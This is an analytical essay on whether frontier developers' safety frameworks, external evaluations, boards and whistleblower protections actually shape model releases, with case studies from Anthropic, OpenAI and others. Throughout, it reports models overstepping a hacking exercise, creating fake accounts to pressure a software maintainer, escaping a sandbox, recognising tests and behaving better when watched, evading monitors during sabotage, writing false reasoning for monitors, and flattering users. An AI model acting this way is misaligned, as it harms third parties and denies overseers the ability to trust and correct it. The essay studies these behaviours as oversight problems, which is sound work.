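An outside tester can supply a result that the company didn't produce itself. How informative that result is depends on the terms of the tester's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these into what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Testers often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers but not examine its internal workings or retrain it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who finds nothing dangerous in a week may have run out of time. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

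METR (2026) reports that it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay, using Anthropic's API, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publication, and concern an early version of the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Working without pay removes one reason to be lenient, but Anthropic still decides how much METR sees. METR also refers readers to its later assessment for its broader view, so "tested by METR" can mean quite different amounts of scrutiny.

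OpenAI has disclosed that some external tests finished after its staff were already using a model widely. Such tests can still inform the public release, but they come too late to prevent harm during that internal use.

Even on limited terms, outsiders find things that the developer missed. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour as "very low". The following month, AISI found that the model had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise and acted against real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed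 internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so customers wouldn't have seen the same rate.

Preparing for an outside review can also help a developer find incidents that its earlier searches did not. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. It found a fourth only after gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

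In the September card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents. The incidents didn't strictly contradict the June card, because the rating doesn't cover every kind of misbehaviour. But Anthropic revised the rating within three months, which suggests that its tests before release had made it too confident.

### When models recognise the test

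As Bengio and colleagues noted, models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This may make it harder for testers to notice when a model has recognised a test, since monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

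Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models recognise the test. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in real use, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, but the system card would show the same result.

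There is some early evidence that recognising a test does change a model's behaviour. The pseudonymous writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. It took only a couple of days, the comparison covers a single environment, and no real user would write such a line. Still, the drop in the newer model is large.

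Models' ability to recognise tests also makes progress harder to judge. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers re-examined the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. An ordinary reader of a system card, who has less information than either organisation, is unlikely to be able to tell.

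Failures remain much more informative than passes when a model can recognise tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that a test isn't real is therefore a weak reason to dismiss what it does in that test. As models get better at recognising tests, readers should give more weight to the failures in a card and less to the passes.

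### Whether candour counts

Defenders of the current system can reply that outsiders know about this weakness largely because developers test for it, let others test for it and publish what they find. A careless company would not have checked, so its card would report fewer problems. This argument is mostly right about honesty. In September, for example, Anthropic reported that its model had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. A company that volunteers such findings is probably more believable when it reports good news. The argument also implies that a simple count of admitted problems would favour the developers that look least hard.

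But if a developer's safety process is effective as well as frank, the developer should also correct its results for the problem it discloses. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked for such a correction in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet cheema found little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers therefore know to discount the good results, but not by how much.

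Anthropic could probably have produced at least a rough estimate, since peralice got one for a single test in a couple of days by adding one line to a prompt. If the fall from 34% to 7% is typical, which is far from certain, the misbehaviour rates in a card could be about a fifth of the true rates. An error that large would matter more than most of the rest of the card to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

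## Release decisions when a model came near a threshold

Even if every result in a system card is accurate, the card doesn't show whether the company would have released the model in the same way without a safety framework. If formal process makes releases safer, it should sometimes change a release. Since 2024, a few models have come close enough to a threshold, or worried enough people inside the company, to test whether it does.

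### How to judge a single case

For each release, it helps to establish what the rule required, what the evaluation showed, what the company did, what it gave up by doing so, and what it would probably have done without the rule. Nobody can observe the last of these, so it has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as how the company handled a similar model that the rule didn't cover, what a competitor without the rule did when facing the same choice, or the timing of the company's actions. If a company tightens its security the week after a break-in, the break-in explains the change at least as well as the framework does.

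Easy precautions are weak evidence that a company's safety framework binds it, because the company might have taken them anyway. Suppose we think the framework is equally likely to bind the company or not, and that a company bound by its framework would add safeguards near a threshold 95% of the time. If an unbound company would also add them 70% of the time, to protect its reputation, then seeing the safeguards raises our confidence that the framework binds only from 50% to 58%. If the step is so burdensome that an unbound company would take it only 10% of the time, our confidence rises to about 90%.

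Case studies can make safety rules look more or less effective than they are. Outsiders mostly learn that a model came near a threshold when the company announces it, and companies prefer to announce the cases where they were cautious. But a rule can also take effect too early for anyone to see, for example if engineers build filters months ahead because they expect the next model to need them.

### Claude Opus 4

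Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time required a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that crossed its threshold for helping non-experts make biological and similar weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants asked to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not determined that it had. It released the model with filters for weapons-related conversations and tighter security around the model's weights.

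The rule changed the terms of the release, but there is no public sign that it changed the date. The added burden was fairly modest. The filters used extra computing power and blocked some questions from legitimate biologists, and the release also required security work.

The best evidence that the rule mattered is that Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these protections. The same executives, with the same general attitude to risk, treated the two models differently, in line with their test results. A careful company might have done this without a written threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added protections in a similar position in 2025, but both had frameworks too, so their decisions don't show what a company without one would have done.

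Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the Level 3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees trying to steal the weights. The change looks bad because the company relaxed a requirement that was about to apply. It is also evidence that the requirement constrained the company somewhat, since a company that ignored its own rules would have had no reason to change this one. On balance, the framework probably gave the model stronger protections sooner than it would otherwise have had them.

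### Caution without a rule: Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The model was therefore probably dangerous, at least to software whose flaws attackers already knew about.

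Anthropic's safety framework doesn't seem to have required it to restrict the release of its most capable model. The framework's firm commitments covered chemical and biological weapons, and its delay clauses covered AI research, so neither applied to a model whose main danger was its ability to hack. Anthropic still gave up wider sales of the model for about two months. It may have lost less than it appears, because a limited release also saves scarce computing power and attracts a lot of attention.

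Formal process may still have contributed by providing information. Anthropic routinely tested for hacking ability, and without those tests its executives would have known less about the model they were about to sell. But no written rule determined their decision. A customer who predicted this release from the framework's text would have expected fewer restrictions than Anthropic imposed.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The two months of limited access had given defenders time to repair software and Anthropic time to build its safeguards, so the delay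 plausibly improved safety somewhat.

Anthropic then pulled both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos because of US export controls, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a release that a company's own process has approved. The study treats the episode as a matter of national security, so it isn't evidence that Fable's safeguards were inadequate. The interruption was temporary, and by September Anthropic had released the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

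### GPT-6 Astra: the words and the events

Astra is the most important case because OpenAI's rule was much stricter than the one for Claude Opus 4. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard".

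OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the framework. It wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach of Hugging Face | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | No duty to halt, because no model had a Critical rating |
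| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused only the Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Extra safeguards during development, and a halt if the model was Critical and no Critical standard existed |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework | An update before any model became Critical |
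| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risk during development |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The same, and before release as well |
| 3 September | Released Astra and published its system card | Published test results and reasons for the release |

OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. Activities that complied with these controls could continue. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) described the steps as following the framework's rules. That is a little generous, since the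 framework's rule is to halt development and OpenAI paused only part of it.

OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, the instruction to halt applies to models that reach the Critical threshold, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. Second, the instruction applies only until the company has specified a standard, and the new controls could count as one. The framework doesn't require the standard to be public or specify how demanding it must be. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced the controls the next day, so under the second defence any duty to halt could have lasted less than 24 hours.

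The defence is a plausible reading of the text, but it means the rule requires little. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before a model got this far, and it was still working on the revision on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its post of 1 September used the old definition of Critical and didn't mention a new version. Outsiders could read about the safeguards in blog posts but had no standard written in advance to compare them with. Even the existing standard for the lower "High" rating was "super vague", according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

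The word "expect" makes the update a forecast rather than a promise, so OpenAI probably didn't break its framework by missing it. But by late August it was deciding what was good enough for a model it badly wanted to release, which is what a standard written in advance is meant to prevent.

### Whether Astra was ready

OpenAI seems to have been cautious about the rating itself. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that some of these flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and during it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. The outside testers at Irregular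 saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI didn't use that result to argue against a Critical rating.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes the case for releasing the model. It covers misuse by customers and harmful actions the model takes by itself.

The evidence on misuse is fairly good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Refusals alone still don't give enough protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI therefore added filters outside the model and applied stricter limits to suspicious accounts. It also withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get them.

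The evidence is weaker on harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the hacking evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and gave models a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the temptation in the first test was obvious, and we would also expect a perfect score from a model that recognised it was being tested.

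AISI's simulations were less reassuring. Transformer reports that Astra wrote malicious code and attempted social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) in a setting like those of the summer's incidents. It attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but customers don't always give them. Astra often wrote that the setting might be simulated, so it could behave better when the targets are real.

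OpenAI addresses the remaining risk with a system that monitors the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop it. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to do so while carrying out sabotage. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, but the monitors are the last safeguard, so they have to work even when the model is trying to evade them.

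Transformer called the launch irresponsible and noted that two OpenAI employees had publicly said they were very worried about developments related to Astra. About a day before OpenAI announced the coming rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer, as The Stack reported. His warning was about scaling up future models, so it doesn't strictly contradict this release, but it is hard to reconcile with much confidence in the monitoring.

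A restricted release was probably reasonable given the risk of misuse. But OpenAI's finding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm from the model's own behaviour depends more on judgement than on its measurements.

### What the framework changed for Astra

The breach triggered the two-week training pause, although the pause sounds more like the framework at work than any other part of the story. OpenAI writes that it paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. In the days before the 7 August announcement, staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was already slowing research to improve security. Any company would probably have done something similar in that situation, even without a policy on capability thresholds.

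A different step can be traced to the threshold itself, and it is probably the clearest sign of a treatment effect in this case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required its new monitoring for training and evaluations in which strong models could use tools. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every internal use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and many projects had to wait until they complied.

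The restriction on advanced cyber functions is less informative, because OpenAI might well have imposed it on Astra even without a rule. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview in much the same way when no rule required it.

These steps placed a substantial burden on OpenAI. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and it held back its largest planned training run until late August. The delay to the release is harder to measure. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, but it had published no earlier release date to compare with. A White House official told Axios, though, that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release.

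A comparison with Anthropic offers some further evidence that written commitments to halt have some force. OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development in some circumstances, while Anthropic had in February dropped its own commitment to pause. After both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, OpenAI paused some of its work. Anthropic argued that a pause was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

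But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) shows that the companies' situations also differed. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused. Either fact could explain the different decisions, even if the framework had no effect.

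Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. By that test the record is mixed. The pause slowed OpenAI for a few weeks, and the company used the time to improve its security and monitoring, but it restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it had finished rating Astra. It later disclosed that it had been training a stronger model since that same day, and by 1 September that model was already working on a famous mathematics problem.

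The framework probably made Astra's internal use safer and delayed its release somewhat. It is unlikely to have determined whether OpenAI would release the model that autumn.

### When the warning lost

In two earlier OpenAI releases, a review took place but had little influence on the decision. Neither model was near a threshold for severe harm, but both releases show how a process can fail when a launch is close.

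OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after publishing the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which required tests for dangerous capabilities before release. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed these tests into about a week and had sent invitations to a launch party before the results were in. One employee told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

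The tests took place, and OpenAI rated the model "medium" risk overall, a level at which the framework allowed release. The company formally complied, but with a public launch days away, it had little room to act on a bad result. The case closely matches decoupling, although no evidence has emerged that longer testing would have changed the rating. Without the framework, OpenAI would probably have launched on the same day with fewer tests.

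In the second case, OpenAI released an update to the same model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including about delusions and harmful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published that May, the company said that its standard tests had looked good and that a small group of trial users had liked the new version, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the good test and trial results.

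A tester's unease could not formally block the launch, as a failed safety test could have, even though it turned out to be the better evidence. OpenAI would have lost very little by waiting a week or two to investigate. It later promised to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is not quantitative.

### Developers without a published framework

It would help to know how a developer without a framework behaves when its model comes near a threshold. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral AI are the obvious candidates to study, since neither was among the twelve companies with published frameworks in METR's December 2025 count.

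DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Anyone could then run the model without the company's filters, and DeepSeek had no way to recall it. The accompanying report described no dangerous-capability evaluations. That September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The gap is too large to dismiss on the grounds that the centre had a national interest in the result.

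This fits the idea that companies with more process release better-protected models, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions near a threshold. DeepSeek's and Mistral's models were less capable than the best American ones, so they may not have reached the level where any framework would have required more protection. If R1 was well below every threshold, a company with a framework could have tested it for a month and still released it.

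Whether a developer publishes weights doesn't neatly separate the two groups either. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after it published a framework. Mistral has more formal process than its absence from METR's list suggests, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework.

These companies lack a public rule that outsiders could use to judge a particular release. If DeepSeek had privately found a serious danger in R1 and released it anyway, nobody outside the company could have pointed to a broken promise. As openly available models catch up with the ones that triggered safeguards in 2025, the comparison will become more informative, and the lack of a rule will matter more.

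### Counting delays

One way to test whether process changes releases is to count how often companies delay them, and GovAI's study comes closest to doing this. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each model became available in the EU and the UK with when it did in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

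The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 (82%) mainly to regulation. These rules were mostly about data protection, especially the use of personal data for training, so the delays are not clear evidence that regulation makes companies more careful. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited support for other languages. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but their data end before the Commission could enforce the relevant duties.

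Delaying a release in one region does almost nothing to reduce the severe risks that safety frameworks address. If a model launches in America two months before it reaches France, attackers can use it during those two months, and a stolen or misused model can cause damage anywhere. For example, Anthropic launched the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after its American launch, while it was the highest-performing model in the world. European developers could use the same model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

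The count also leaves out the delays that matter most for safety. It includes only delays in Europe relative to the United States, so a model held back everywhere adds nothing to it. OpenAI could have postponed Astra everywhere by a year without raising the 11% figure. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is also hard to fit into this measure, and the study mentions it separately from the main count.

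The number of delays fell over the period. GovAI suggests that this was because companies became better at handling regulation and regulators clarified how the data protection rules apply. Neither the earlier delays nor their decline is evidence of how careful developers were. A count of delays would be informative about safety only if it recorded why each company waited and what it fixed in the meantime.

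The individual cases provide that information, at least roughly. The entries in the final column of the table below are judgements, and some are much less certain than others.

| Release | What the rule required | What the evaluation found | What the company did | Cost | Likely outcome without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards past a weapons threshold | Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed it | Added filters and security, then released | Modest | Released with weaker or later safeguards |
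| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently no limit based on hacking ability | A large jump in exploiting software flaws | Limited access to selected organisations | About two months without wider sales | The same |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Weapons filters, but apparently nothing specific on hacking | Same class of model as Mythos | General release with safeguards, then withdrawal under US export controls | Some diverted requests; later, lost access imposed by the government | Much the same |
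| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A halt until a Critical standard existed, and safeguards before release | Critical in cybersecurity | Partial pause, then release without the strongest cyber functions for most users | Weeks of training and roughly 20% extra computing for monitoring | Released somewhat earlier, with less monitoring inside the company |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests before release | Medium risk, after about a week of testing | Released on schedule | Very little | Released on the same day with fewer tests |
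| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Standard tests, with none for sycophancy | Good scores, but uneasy expert testers | Released, then withdrew within days | A public reversal | The same |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No published rule | No published dangerous-capability evaluation | Published the weights | None | Not applicable |

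## Boards, safety committees and the testimony of staff

Executives usually have the final say on a release. Whether the board and its committees can check them depends on what powers they have and whether their members hear about a danger in time. Companies publish some of these formal powers, but outsiders learn how they work in practice mainly from current and former staff.

### Who can stop a release

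The Future of Life Institute compared decision rights at five companies, using the companies' 2025 frameworks. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so some details may have changed.

| Developer | Who decides | Who advises | Who may overrule | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same officer, who runs the policy | Nobody named below the board | Review decisions, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
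| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reverse a decision or order a different course |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | AGI Safety Council, until version 3.0 stopped naming it | Nobody clearly independent of the executives | No role stated |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Research and product teams, sometimes with a wider review group | Nobody named | No role stated |
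| xAI | Not defined | No body named, though individual staff own particular risks | Nobody named | No role stated |

OpenAI's board has the clearest formal power, but it is a power to reverse decisions, which is weaker than a duty to approve them. A committee that must approve every release can stop one by doing nothing, whereas one that can only reverse the executives' decisions has to learn of the problem, agree that it is serious, and then act against a launch already under way.

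Anthropic's Trust has less direct power. Its five members have no financial stake in the company, and they choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. They can change who supervises the chief executive, but they usually can't block a particular launch. A large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement.

A company's legal form is even weaker evidence. xAI became a benefit corporation, with a stated purpose of helping society, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

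### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit with full control of the business, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within five days, and most of the old board left. The employees may have sincerely wanted Altman back, but they also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

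Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI had, however, expected ChatGPT to be a minor research preview. Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could hardly tell how well they were working. She has an interest in defending Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not drive the board's decision. That review never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, so outsiders can't check its reasoning.

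The board wasn't trying to stop a release, so this is only an indirect test of a safety veto. But if Toner is right about ChatGPT, the board couldn't have stopped that launch, whatever its legal powers. Its main power, dismissing the chief executive, was so disruptive that staff and investors had strong reasons to oppose its use. A power to delay one product by two weeks would be much easier to use.

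OpenAI's current arrangement includes a narrower power over model releases. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety throughout the business. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releasing models such as Astra. At the time of that report, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents.

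The evidence on the board's independence is mixed. Tech Brew reports that the board is filled with Altman's allies. But in September 2026 the committee gained Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible way to judge his own committee too.

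A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear whether the committee or the executives made the decision, but someone at OpenAI was able to stop a launch because of a test result.

### What insiders said in 2026

David Robinson's testimony bears most directly on formal process. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had resigned after three and a half years at the company.

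Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He thought his colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that the company could not take enough care while it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He wants AI companies to borrow those industries' layers of backup, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

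His most specific claim concerns an incident after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards. He says a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. If this is accurate, OpenAI had no adequate plan for responding to the alarm.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the incidents but not really Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches, to which the cancelled GPT-6.1 launch is a better answer.

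Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). This is a judgement about whether anyone should be building such systems at this speed, so it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic's safety process works.

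Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His response is more informative because he still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose by agreeing.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the problems were fixable,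 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Both replies are compatible with what the employees said, because a safety process works as intended when staff doubt that a model is safe and the company holds it back for that reason.

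Most of the formal powers described above concern releases, but the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI's committee could refuse to release a model that employees had already been using for months. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." To limit this risk, a board needs a say over training and internal deployment, and needs to hear about both before they begin.

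### Whistleblowing on paper and in practice

Staff who can't persuade their managers need a safe way to tell someone else. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably have covered Robinson but might not have covered Coxon. It would not have given either of them much protection for a public essay or post.

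The Future of Life Institute rated companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as how staff can report a concern and who investigates it. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to matter. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy, while the scores for Google and Meta are based partly on their answers to the institute's survey.

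Meta shows the clearest mismatch between policy and record. The institute's reviewers considered its score reasonable, but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a danger will probably care more about how the company treated the last critic than about the wording of its policy.

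OpenAI has a mixed record too. Until May 2024 it asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it and now has a public policy that forbids retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

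A more recent case is harder to judge. Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the company hadn't disclosed what kind of information was involved, though he accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal any technical secret. If the researchers leaked trade secrets, the dismissals were fairly ordinary, but if they were passing on evidence of a danger, other staff will have learned to keep quiet. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which happened by having an independent person review the case and publish a summary.

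### How much weight testimony can bear

Insiders can reveal facts that no system card contains. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker found the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. An outsider relying on the promise would have overestimated the company's effort at least tenfold.

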